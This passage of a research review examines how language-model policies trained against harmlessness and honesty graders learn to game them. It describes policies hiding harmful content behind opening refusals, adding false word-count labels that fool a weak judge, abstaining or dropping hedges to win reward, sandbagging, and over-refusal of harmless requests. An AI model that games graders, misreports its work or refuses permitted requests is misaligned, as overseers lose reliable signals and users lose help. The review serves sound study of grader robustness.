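Eleven runs, including Qwen runs and three Llama runs with weaker or stronger optimization, trained on Jev's probability, with or without the helpfulness reward. With Qwen3Guard as the reference, the amount fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven, while the share rose in nine. With gpt-oss as the reference, the amount fell in 10 of the 11. HarmBench's own classifier also showed large improvements, so the gains were not limited to Jev's scores.

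The HarmBench figures depend heavily on when training stops. The Llama run that ended at 15.3% had been at 1.3% a hundred steps earlier. A run that used GPT-4o-mini's verdicts as its reward went from 73.0% at step 100 to 1.7% at step 200 and 7.7% at the end. With only two runs per reward, small differences between the rows mean little.

### When the missed harm grew

Turning Jev's probability into a yes-or-no reward reversed the result. The policy received 1 for any answer with a probability of harm below 50%, and 0 otherwise. Confidently missed harm rose significantly in both Llama runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 points. HarmBench attack success still fell to about 16%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have seen an improvement. The StrongREJECT score, which measures how useful answers are to an attacker, worsened slightly from 0.018 before training to 0.021 and 0.022.

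The yes-or-no reward scores an answer with a 45% chance of being harmful the same as one with a 1% chance, so training does not favor the second. For harmful prompts, all eight rewards in a group were equal in 92% of groups under the yes-or-no reward, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. The model learns nothing from such groups. Lee and colleagues add that the remaining groups had a much wider spread of rewards. The wider spread should matter less, because GRPO divides by it.

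The increase may also depend on the topic. In an analysis planned after the results, it was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, and only with Qwen3Guard as the reference. The researchers did not try the yes-or-no reward on Qwen. When they rewarded GPT-4o-mini's yes-or-no verdicts, confidently missed harm rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of these changes was significant.

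The runs with WildGuard as the reward came closest to what tests on edited answers would predict. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, inserting a refusal flipped many of WildGuard's verdicts, and in these runs the policy learned to produce such answers itself. As judged by gpt-oss, WildGuard's confident misses rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of answers in one run, a significant change, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other. Most of the answers behind this rise open with a refusal and then provide what the user asked for.

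Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of the 310 late answers of this kind unsafe, and its measure of missed harm stayed flat. A developer using it as the only reference grader would have concluded that nothing was wrong. StrongREJECT's scores support gpt-oss's results, since they ended higher than before training in both runs (0.046 and 0.031). HarmBench attack success fell to 4.0% and 6.3%.

### What human annotators and stronger judges found

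The reference graders can be wrong too, so two people labelled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability. The sample included 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for eight of these 60 (13.3%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 23%), including two of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe rather than controversial. Qwen3Guard therefore overstated how much harm Jev had confidently missed by a factor of seven to nine.

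The human labels are also uncertain. The two annotators' Cohen's kappa was 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they disagreed, the final label came from one designated annotator. Counting an answer as harmful if either annotator said so raises the number of harmful answers from eight to 20 of the 60, still far below Qwen3Guard's count. The annotators never agreed that a confidently passed answer was harmful.

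If Qwen3Guard overstated missed harm by the same factor throughout training, missed harm still fell as reported. The audit cannot test whether that factor stayed the same, because it covered only answers from late in training. Those answers also came from runs with a KL penalty ten times as strong as in the main runs. Among answers that both Jev and Qwen3Guard labeled safe, people judged about 0.1% harmful, after the researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the sample. This suggests that the two graders did not both miss a large amount of the same harm, although the estimate rests on only two harmful answers.

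Across the whole sample, annotators labelled as harmful ten answers that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one. Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges share a blind spot. But the annotators also disagreed about these ten answers, so they are a poor test of whether stronger judges would miss obvious harm.

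The low catch rate matters for delegation, where only a cheap judge's uncertain cases go to a stronger one, because confident misses never reach the second judge. Sending them would have helped little here. In the uncertain cases, GPT-4o-mini caught seven of nine harmful answers but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight and flagged 26%. In the test before training, raising the confidence threshold to 99% reduced Jev's confident misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of the harmful answers, but 63% of all answers would have gone to the second judge.

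### Over-refusal is a change in behaviour

A policy that starts refusing harmless requests may get a better harmlessness score. This gain is not an artifact in the sense used here, because the answers do contain less harm. The score rises because the policy helps with fewer requests of every kind, and a harmlessness grader does not measure that loss of helpfulness.

The table shows how often the policies refused the borderline but safe prompts in OR-Bench-Hard after training. Where there are two figures, they come from the two runs.

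| Reward | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 28.7% | 17.9% |
| Jev's probability | 25.6%, 15.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% |
| Jev's probability, plus helpfulness | 42.8%, 22.9% | 70.2%, 26.6% |
| Jev's probability, or GPT-4o-mini if Jev is unsure | 49.7%, 39.3% | 74.3%, 17.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini's verdict | 29.7%, 31.5% | 19.2%, 15.5% |
| Jev's yes or no | 9.0%, 24.0% | not tested |
| WildGuard's probability | 59.1%, 19.6% | not tested |

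With Jev's probability as the reward, Llama became safer and refused fewer borderline prompts. The HarmBench attack success rate against Qwen also fell, from 24.0% to about 5%, but Qwen's over-refusal rose sharply. In the run where over-refusal reached 76.9%, the share of borderline prompts Qwen answered fell from 82.1% to 23.1%. The same proportional drop in compliance with HarmBench requests would have cut attack success to about 6.8%, close to the actual 4.7%, so much of the gain could have come from refusing anything that looked dangerous. In the other Qwen run, the same calculation gives 15.3%, far above the actual 5.3%, so Qwen had become better at telling harmful requests from borderline ones.

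Delegation raised over-refusal in both Llama runs without clearly improving safety. This may be because GPT-4o-mini flagged many harmless answers as harmful, which took reward away from them.

Over-refusal tests can also miss a loss of helpfulness. Llama policies trained only with Jev's probability lost to the original model on AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions at every checkpoint tested, according to gpt-oss. Their final answers in the main runs averaged 183 and 283 tokens, compared with 444 for the original. Adding the helpfulness reward raised the final win rates to 59% and 53%, though the answers were still shorter than the original's.

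Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, also reward helpfulness on harmless prompts to keep the model from refusing everything. For harmful prompts, their safety reward is 1 minus the highest harm score that OpenAI's moderation classifier gives the final answer. Almost any bland reply would do well on that measure. They argue that models often refuse because their reasoning avoids unsafe interpretations of a prompt, so they added a separate reward for exploring harmful ideas in the reasoning while still rewarding a safe final answer. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and over-refusal among the open models of similar size and type that they compared. When they applied the combined reward to the whole response instead of treating the reasoning and the answer separately, helpfulness on harmless prompts declined.

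### How much of the gain was an artifact

Lee and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how far growth in hidden harm offset the visible gains. Visible harm, which the training judge flagged or was unsure about, is all the harm that a reference grader found minus the training judge's confident misses. If visible harm falls while confident misses rise, part of the apparent improvement is false. The table applies this to six Llama runs, with changes in percentage points of all answers to harmful prompts.

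| Reward and run | Reference grader | Visible harm | Confident misses | All harm |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jev's probability, first | Qwen3Guard | −6.4 | −0.9 | −7.3 |
| Jev's probability, second | Qwen3Guard | −9.5 | −0.4 | −9.9 |
| Jev's yes or no, first | Qwen3Guard | −2.1 | +1.5 | −0.6 |
| Jev's yes or no, second | Qwen3Guard | −8.8 | +1.7 | −7.1 |
| WildGuard's probability, first | gpt-oss | −7.8 | +1.1 | −6.7 |
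| WildGuard's probability, second | gpt-oss | −11.3 | +0.4 | −10.9 |

With Jev's probability as the reward, confident misses fell along with visible harm, so these runs give no evidence that the gain was an artifact. With the yes-or-no reward, new confident misses offset about 70% of the visible gain in one run and 20% in the other. In the WildGuard runs, they offset about 14% and 3%. The policy learned to hide some harm behind refusals, but it stopped producing considerably more harm than it hid.

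These percentages could be too low for the yes-or-no runs. In those runs, a harmful answer earned full reward even if Jev gave it a 30% chance of being harmful, but the table counts that harm as visible. The percentages could also be too high, because Qwen3Guard labelled many answers harmful that people did not. Nobody audited the yes-or-no or WildGuard runs by hand, which are the runs where hidden harm seemed to grow.

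## Training on honesty graders: abstention, hedging and admitted errors

A harmlessness grader assesses whether an answer could help someone do damage, while an honesty grader needs a standard for what is true, or for what the model being graded would have answered without pressure to answer differently. Depending on its design, an honesty grader can reward true statements, statements that match the model's beliefs, suitable expressions of uncertainty, or admissions of fault.

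A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. When *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) asked the largest GPT-3 model what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The answer is false, but it may have been the model's best guess, since GPT-3 learned from text that repeats the superstition.

A reward meant for true statements can end up reinforcing plausible ones instead, as happened when Wang's judges increasingly accepted fluent but wrong solutions. A policy can also avoid false statements by making no statements at all.

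Beliefs are harder to grade because nobody can observe them directly. One approximation is to ask the model the same question many times and treat its most common answer as its belief. If a developer recalculated that answer during training, the model could get a perfect score by always giving the same answer to a question, whether or not that answer was correct.

A model trained to express uncertainty can raise its score by attaching the same hedge to every answer. If it is right 70% of the time and always says "I'm about 70% sure", it is perfectly calibrated on average, but readers can't tell which answers to check. Admissions of fault can be just as uninformative. "I may not have followed every instruction" is true of almost any answer, so readers learn nothing from it about the answer they are reading.

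In each case, the score could improve because training changed the information the model has learned, how readily it states that information, or only the wording of its answers.

### When "No comment" counts as true

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false, so "No comment" and "I don't know" counted as truthful even if the model could have given the right answer. They pointed out that a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by writing "No comment" every time, so they also recorded whether each answer was informative.

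The best model tested on TruthfulQA, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. Another 37% avoided falsehoods without telling the reader much. A human participant scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures. Changing GPT-3's prompt significantly affected its truthfulness but not its share of answers that were both true and informative. Someone who reported only truthfulness could therefore have mistaken more evasive answers for more honest ones.

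Counting only true and informative answers creates the opposite problem, because it gives a model no reason to abstain when it is unsure. Suppose a model is sure of its answers to 60 of 100 questions and gets 54 of those right. If it guessed on the other 40, it would get 8 right. The table compares three ways of scoring this model, assuming every attempted answer is informative.

| What the model does | Truthful | True and informative | Half a point for abstaining |
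|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers everything | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Abstains when unsure | 94 | 54 | 74 |
| Always abstains | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Only the scoring rule in the last column rewards abstaining when unsure. It gives one point for a right answer, half a point for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. A developer can raise this threshold by giving more credit for abstaining.

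Later work has paid more attention to credit for abstaining. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) cites Kalai and colleagues (2025), who argue that graders encourage guessing if they give no credit for abstaining. It also cites Wei and colleagues (2025), who reduced false answers by training with three levels of reward.

### Eleven rejected answers

The half-point reward still depends on a grader to decide which answers are right. Yue and Vance studied what happens when the grader is wrong. They did 814 GRPO runs with two policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In each run, they trained a policy on 750 short factual questions for 120 steps, then tested it on about 750 others. The graders included an answer key, five open models of roughly the policies' size, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

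The smaller judges received no reference answer and returned a probability that the policy's answer was correct. With an acceptance threshold of 50%, they accepted so many wrong answers that the policies seldom learned to abstain, so the researchers raised the threshold. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted about 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

When Qwen3.5-9B judged Llama's answers, this meant accepting only those it gave a probability above 0.98. The judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected the answer. Before training, Llama correctly answered 12 of its 17 training questions about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers.

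Suppose seven answers in a GRPO group are "Rome" and one is "I don't know". If the judge accepts "Rome", each "Rome" answer gets an advantage of about +0.4, and the abstention gets −2.6. If the judge rejects "Rome", the signs reverse and training strongly reinforces "I don't know".

Yue and Vance tested the trained policies on a separate list of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 of the former states. After training, it responded "I don't know" for 98% of these, including Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, but for only 1% of the present-day states whose capitals it had named correctly.

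Some of this loss would have happened with any very strict grader. When an answer key randomly rejected enough correct answers to produce a similar overall abstention rate, Llama declined to name 54% of the former capitals it knew. To isolate the effect of the 12 answers, the researchers replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from another judge, then changed only the verdicts on those 12.

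| Correct former-state answers rejected in training | Known capitals Llama refused | Known capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure comes from only two runs, which sometimes differed widely. With none of the 12 rejected, one Llama run refused 9% of the questions about capitals and the other refused 54%. But every run with all 12 rejected refused more than any run of the same policy with none rejected, and nothing else about the grader had changed. This is strong evidence that a few verdicts on one kind of question can lead a policy to stop answering it.

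The policies also refused to give answers that their judges would have accepted. At the strictest setting, Llama refused between 62% and 95% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted, depending on the judge. The same happened with questions asking which country a place is in. On new questions of this kind that Llama had reliably answered before training, policies trained with the strict judges refused 83%, compared with 42% after training with random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

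Yue and Vance then prevented the trained policies from writing "I don't know" or similar phrases, so they had to answer. Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had previously declined to name. Across all four strict judges tested this way, the figure was 95% for Llama and 90% for Qwen. Training had therefore changed the policies' willingness to answer but left nearly all of their knowledge of these capitals intact. Under TruthfulQA's standard, "I don't know" is a truthful answer to a factual question, but here it was usually false as a statement about what the model could answer.

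Some abstentions hide a loss of knowledge. On one set of questions, the check against the answer key matched strings too literally and rejected more than a third of the correct answers. Four of the six Qwen runs trained with this check ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. When the researchers blocked that reply, the models from these four runs got 4% of new questions right, compared with 26% for the model before this training.

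### Why the usual scores missed the lost capitals

An ordinary test set contains few questions about any one category. Of the 750 questions in the test set that covered capitals, only 11 asked for a former capital that Llama knew. If Llama refused all 11, its overall abstention rate would rise by about 1.5 percentage points, and a developer could easily mistake that for normal variation between runs.

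The table shows Llama's results on this test set with different graders. The score is the training reward recalculated with the true answers and multiplied by 100. The judge's middle setting accepts as many answers as the answer key does, so it would be a natural choice for a developer.

| Grader used in training | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | Score | Known former capitals refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
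| Answer key | 11% | 10% | 83.7 | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, lenient | 18% | 1% | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, middle setting | 6% | 26% | 81.0 | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strictest | under 1% | 61% | 69.0 | 98% |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting cuts wrong answers by two-thirds and barely changes the score. But Llama then refuses to answer on an average of 42% of the former capitals it knew, which the first three columns don't show. Individual runs ranged from 10% to 68%.

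The problem was not visible in the total number of withheld answers either. Policies trained with the strictest judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections at the same abstention rate. The judges had changed which questions the policies refused, with more refusals in some categories and fewer in others.

Another set of hand-edited verdicts, this time with a lenient grader, shows the effect most clearly. When the 12 training answers were accepted, Llama refused 5% of the questions about former capitals whose answers it knew. When all 12 were rejected, it refused 90%. Its overall abstention rate was 8% in the first case and 6% in the second, so the model that refused most of these questions appeared slightly more willing to answer overall. Using a majority vote of five judges did not prevent these refusals.

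Yue and Vance recommend counting refusals separately for each kind of question. This helps only if the developer divides the questions into the right kinds. Llama kept answering questions about familiar countries, so a single category for "capitals" could have hidden much of the damage.

### Why answer form spread and knowledge did not

A grader also makes mistakes about individual answers, and these had much less effect on new questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted about 35% of wrong answers according to a fixed rule with no pattern a policy could detect. After policies were trained against it, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers to the training questions but 35% to 36% of their wrong answers to new ones. The policies had learned which wrong answers the grader accepted for particular questions, which did not help them on new questions.

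Correct verdicts were not much more useful. As a simple baseline, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each new question from the untrained model and had it abstain on the questions where its answers agreed least. They set it to abstain as often as the trained policy did. On average, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline, and those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it. The policies corrected some of their answers, but the grader's knowledge accounted for only about one extra correct answer per 100 questions.

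A reward can only select among answers that the policy already gives. Learning that "Belgrade" is right for one question does not teach the policy the capital of Austria-Hungary, but a policy that learns to answer in longer sentences can do so on any topic. When Yue and Vance used a grader that usually accepted wrong answers of five words or more, the policies gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

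The change in form sometimes came with better answers. With OLMo-2-13B as the judge, Llama's answers to one set of questions grew from an average of 15 characters to about 30, because it began to write full sentences. Of the questions it had previously answered wrongly and still answered, it now got about a third right, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. Claude Sonnet decided which answers were right. Yue and Vance read 14 of the corrected answers and found that most clearly corrected a year or a place, though Sonnet had graded a few generously. Writing full sentences may have helped Llama produce facts it already had, but the experiment does not establish how.

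The researchers also tried grading against the untrained policy's own answers. If at least 20 of its 32 samples agreed, that answer earned the reward, and otherwise only "I don't know" did. This comes close to rewarding the policy for stating what it believes. On average, the resulting policies scored within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key. Llama refused to answer 11% of the former-capital questions it knew. The method did worse for Qwen on one set of questions, where the policy learned to state its beliefs but answers with 20 to 25 matching samples were right only 47% of the time.

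All of these results come from questions with answers of a few words, and from runs with a fairly strong KL penalty. Without that penalty, the policies' answers changed much more, and in two runs Llama's accuracy fell by about half. Yue and Vance also considered an experiment closer to harmlessness, with open-ended requests that a model could refuse, but they did not train any policies on it because the judges' mistaken rejections did not cluster in particular categories. The result on capitals therefore doesn't show that safety training makes models abandon whole topics in the same way.

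### How judges react to hedged and confident wording

Instead of withholding an answer with "I don't know", a model can give one and mark it as uncertain. If a judge penalises expressions of doubt, training could remove them without making the answers more accurate.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) measured this penalty with a test called *EMBER*. The researchers had GPT-4o add phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to answers to factual questions, then checked the results by hand. The judges received the correct answer to each question, so they only had to compare the edited answer with it. The table shows how often two of the five judges accepted answers that GPT-4 had originally written.

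| Judge | Answers | Unedited | Confident wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | Correct | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Incorrect | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | Correct | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | Incorrect | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |

The smaller judge rejected about half of the correct answers when they contained a hedge, but hedging affected the larger one far less. Confident wording did not help with either judge. Human judges based their verdicts on correctness, regardless of wording.

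If a developer used the smaller judge as a reward, a policy would earn more reward by dropping every hedge. Removing the hedge from a wrong answer would raise the chance that the judge accepts it from about 13% to 53%. The policy's answers would sound more certain without being more accurate, and readers would lose a warning that was often justified.

These judges are now old, and recent ones do better on a similar test. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 500 pairs of answers to TruthfulQA questions and reworded the wrong answer in each pair to sound definite and the right one to sound tentative. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer in 99.0% of the pairs, Gemma 4 26B in 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b in 92.4%. When the wrong answers cited invented studies and institutions, accuracy dropped to 78.8% for Claude, 51.0% for Gemma and 71.2% for gpt-oss-120b.

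Yin and colleagues did not report how the judges did on the original pairs, so some or all of the judges' errors with assertive wording could have occurred without it. TruthfulQA has also been public since 2021, so a recent judge may recognise the right answer however tentative it sounds. Judges could be more sensitive to tone on questions they can't answer themselves, which is where expressing uncertainty is most useful.

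The grading prompt also affects how much judges favour assertive answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two answers more assertive and measured the change in the probability that judges chose it. With an ordinary prompt, the probability rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the judge. With a second prompt, it rose by 8 to 14 points, which the study attributes to rubric items such as fluency and authority. With a third, it rose by 2 points or less. A developer could therefore strengthen the effect by adding criteria that sound reasonable but reward a confident tone.

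In all three studies, the researchers changed the wording themselves and did not train a model on the judges' verdicts. There is therefore less evidence for honesty than for harmlessness, where several training runs show how policies respond to a grader's weaknesses. Policies trained on honesty verdicts might keep their hedges because they rarely write answers without them, or they might drop the hedges within a few training steps.

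### Training models to confess

A reward can also encourage a model to report its own faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's reasoning models, to write a second output after its main answer. This "confession" lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it broke an instruction.

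The company tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as exploiting a test or making up facts. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This seems to be a share of all answers rather than of violations. If the model broke an instruction in 20% of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

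The confession grader can make mistakes too, so a policy might learn to deceive it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up post by OpenAI researchers, argues that telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick gets more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the grader 50% of the time. But if the model can point to the trick, and the grader accepts that evidence more than 50% of the time, confessing gets more reward than denying.

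OpenAI tested this argument by training a model with a weak judge that graded both its main answers and its confessions. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training continued, the judge caught fewer of these violations in the main answers. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted to nearly all of its violations.

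Barak and colleagues report that the confessions were also accurate when the model had followed its instructions, which rules out the possibility that it simply admitted to violations every time. However, the main answers remained dishonest, and a reader who saw only the letter would still see false word counts in it.

The argument depends on admissions being easier for the grader to check than denials. That seems plausible for word counts or a rigged test, where the model can point to the evidence. It is less clear for a subtle fault that the grader would overlook unless told about it, because a denial would almost always succeed. A model also can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. OpenAI attributes almost all missing confessions to this kind of confusion, including confusion over ambiguous instructions.

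In the follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Another judge model sorted them by whether they admitted the specific misbehaviour each test targeted. After the training, a model that had misbehaved was much more likely to state that it had failed an objective and less likely to write that it was unsure, while confessions in cases without misbehaviour changed little.

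This could mean that the model became better at recognising its faults, became more likely to report faults it already recognised, or learned to replace "I'm not sure whether I complied" with a firmer phrase. The comparison does not distinguish between these possibilities. Yue and Vance made a similar distinction for abstention by blocking "I don't know", and a comparable test here could force the untrained model to choose between "complied" and "did not comply". If it chose correctly about as often as the trained model, training would mostly have changed how often the model commits to an answer.

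The model appeared to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The model was told that the developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it had done so to stay below the limit. The judge counted these as missing confessions, but the researchers read them and called most of them borderline. A grader that checked only for an admission of wrong answers would have given these confessions full marks, even though they left out the motive.

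Both accounts come from OpenAI, which trained the model and describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept. In the harmlessness runs by Lee and colleagues, comparison with human labels revealed a large error in one of the reference graders. A similar error in the model that sorted the confessions would change the conclusions about them too.

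## Which grader designs resist artifacts

Most designs proposed for safety graders have passed only tests on edited answers. A training run is a harder test because the policy can produce answers that nobody thought to try. Most of the evidence from training runs concerns mathematics, factual questions and general answer quality.

### Prompts that ask only about content

The easiest change a developer can make is to the grading prompt. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade the same 600 answers with two prompts. The first was the general rubric, which includes a warning that an opening refusal does not make harmful content safe. Under the second, a shorter prompt in the style of StrongREJECT, the judge must ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and look only for specific, convincing and actionable harmful content.

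The shorter prompt cut the flip rate for a refusal followed by "hypothetically" from 19.9% (58 answers) to 1.7% (five answers). It cut the rate for the reflection on ethics from 4.8% to zero.

The explicit warning in the general rubric was therefore not enough, possibly because the rubric also lists refusals and disclaimers as harmless, and the wrappers add both. The prompts also differ in length and structure, and Zhou and colleagues did not test these differences separately. The shorter prompt may be slightly too strict. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of genuine refusals to which the researchers had added a closing lecture about harm, compared with 0.4% for the general rubric. The 2.3% represents only six refusals, too few to rule out chance.

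Rewording a judge's prompt does not always help. In Wahi's production system, a language model rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code quality, to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. The improvement levelled off over six rounds, and the only reliable gain came from fixing the order in which the judge wrote its output. People supplied the reference ratings for 15 of the 54 code repositories, and a model tuned to match people supplied the rest.

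An early version of this system also shows how the software around a judge can fail. The rewriting model replaced the rubric with placeholder text, so the judge stopped giving ratings, and the software recorded a default of 3 each time. The reference ratings were closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder rubric. A safety pipeline that counts an unreadable verdict as "safe" would have a similar flaw.

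Some guard models resist artifacts without a special prompt. The reasoning guard gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted all nine wrappers with the general rubric. Reasoning alone probably does not explain this, because the GuardReasoner models also reason, but inserted refusals changed many of their verdicts. Reasoning can also take much more compute. The researchers allowed gpt-oss-safeguard-20b up to 4,000 output tokens per verdict, compared with 16 for the judges that used a rubric without reasoning.

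Zhou and colleagues did not use this guard or the shorter prompt as a reward. Their nine wrappers are fixed sentences, and a policy trained with either as its reward could learn wording unlike any of them.

### Training data that pairs artifacts with harm

A developer could weaken the refusal shortcut by adding harmful answers that contain a refusal, which guards' training data lack. Suppose the developer copied every harmful answer in GR-Train that has no refusal, inserted a refusal into each copy, and added the copies to the dataset. About half of the harmful answers would then contain a refusal, and a refusal would multiply the odds that an answer is safe by about 1.7 instead of 158. A guard trained on these data would have to rely much more on the rest of the answer.

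*RRM* (2024) applies a similar idea to reward models. It argues that ordinary training cannot separate what makes an answer suit its prompt from artifacts unrelated to the prompt. Adding altered pairs of answers to the training data improved the reward model's accuracy on test pairs and the quality of policies trained with it. These results are stronger evidence than a test on edited answers, but they concern general preferences rather than harm.

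A later experiment was less successful. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) looked for behaviours that policies had learned to exploit and retrained the reward model on them. The retrained model did not prevent reward hacking. Its accuracy on test pairs rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, so a developer could not have used that figure to predict whether training would go better.

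Both results may be right. Altering the data can weaken a known artifact, but a policy trained against the new model can still learn to exploit a different one. The two papers also used different data and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how well the method works in general.

Feng and colleagues repaired guards without retraining them by switching off the components behind the shortcut. The search for these components used 300 examples per guard and one GPU, and the repaired guards take no longer to run. On BeaverTails, a dataset not used in the search, the repair cut the average failure rate from 17% to 4%. GuardReasoner 1B improved least and still failed on 11.7% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest. Feng and colleagues did not train any policies against the repaired guards.

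### Why extra votes may add little

Developers can also combine several graders into a jury and take the majority verdict. This works well only if the graders make different mistakes.

Suppose each grader misses 20% of harmful answers. If their errors are independent, three graders reach the wrong majority when at least two of them miss the same answer:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

Now suppose 15% of harmful answers are disguised in a way that every grader misses, and the graders' remaining errors are independent. Each grader still misses 20% of harmful answers overall, but voting helps much less.

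| Number of graders | Missed harm, independent errors | Missed harm, shared blind spot |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 15.2% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 15.0% |

A stricter jury could label an answer safe only if every member judges it safe. With independent errors, three graders would miss 0.8% of harmful answers. But if each one wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, the jury would flag about 14% of them. A policy trained on those verdicts would lose reward for many harmless answers and might start to refuse harmless requests. With the shared blind spot, the jury would still miss 15% of harmful answers, so the developer would accept the extra false alarms for a small improvement in detecting harmful answers.

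Researchers can estimate how many independent judges a jury is worth from the average correlation between its members' errors, ρ. For n judges, the formula is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 test items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges (1/0.39).

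Using judges from different model families helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling in online shopping, tested 21 combinations of model and prompt. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The full panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but it was more accurate than any single member. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that its ten judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones and finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed does not eliminate shared errors.

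Asking the same model again adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), errors across repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model had correlations of at least 0.94 on one benchmark. The accuracy of the smallest model mentioned, Qwen3-1.7B, rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. That model was wrong more often than right, so even independent votes probably would not have helped it.

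Unlike these studies, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant graded safety. They compared a jury of larger models, a jury of smaller ones, and a jury of three models chosen because they agreed closely with people, resisted artifacts and had biases that might cancel out. Those three were Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. This jury was the least sensitive to artifacts, but apologies and the order of the answers still influenced it. All three juries agreed with people about as well as the best single judges, or better.

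The members' individual scores suggest why. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B both strongly favoured apologies in the tie test, so they could outvote Command R Plus, which barely reacted to apologies. In the win-rate test, Llama 3 70B and Command R Plus both favoured the first answer, so they could outvote Claude 3 Sonnet, which favoured the second.

Yue and Vance tested a jury of judges as the training reward for factual questions. Four of the judges came from different developers, but when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. At the strictest setting, a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the 12 correct training answers about former states. The policies trained on those votes refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they knew. A single strict judge had done similar damage, so the jury did not solve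 the problem. It also required more grading, since a training run needs up to 30,720 verdicts from each judge, or about 154,000 from all five.

### Blocking patterns as they appear

If a developer knows which artifact a grader accepts, a simple rule can reject every answer that contains it. Lyu and colleagues tried this in four mathematics runs, which repeated earlier runs with the same starting policy and judge but blocked one pattern throughout.

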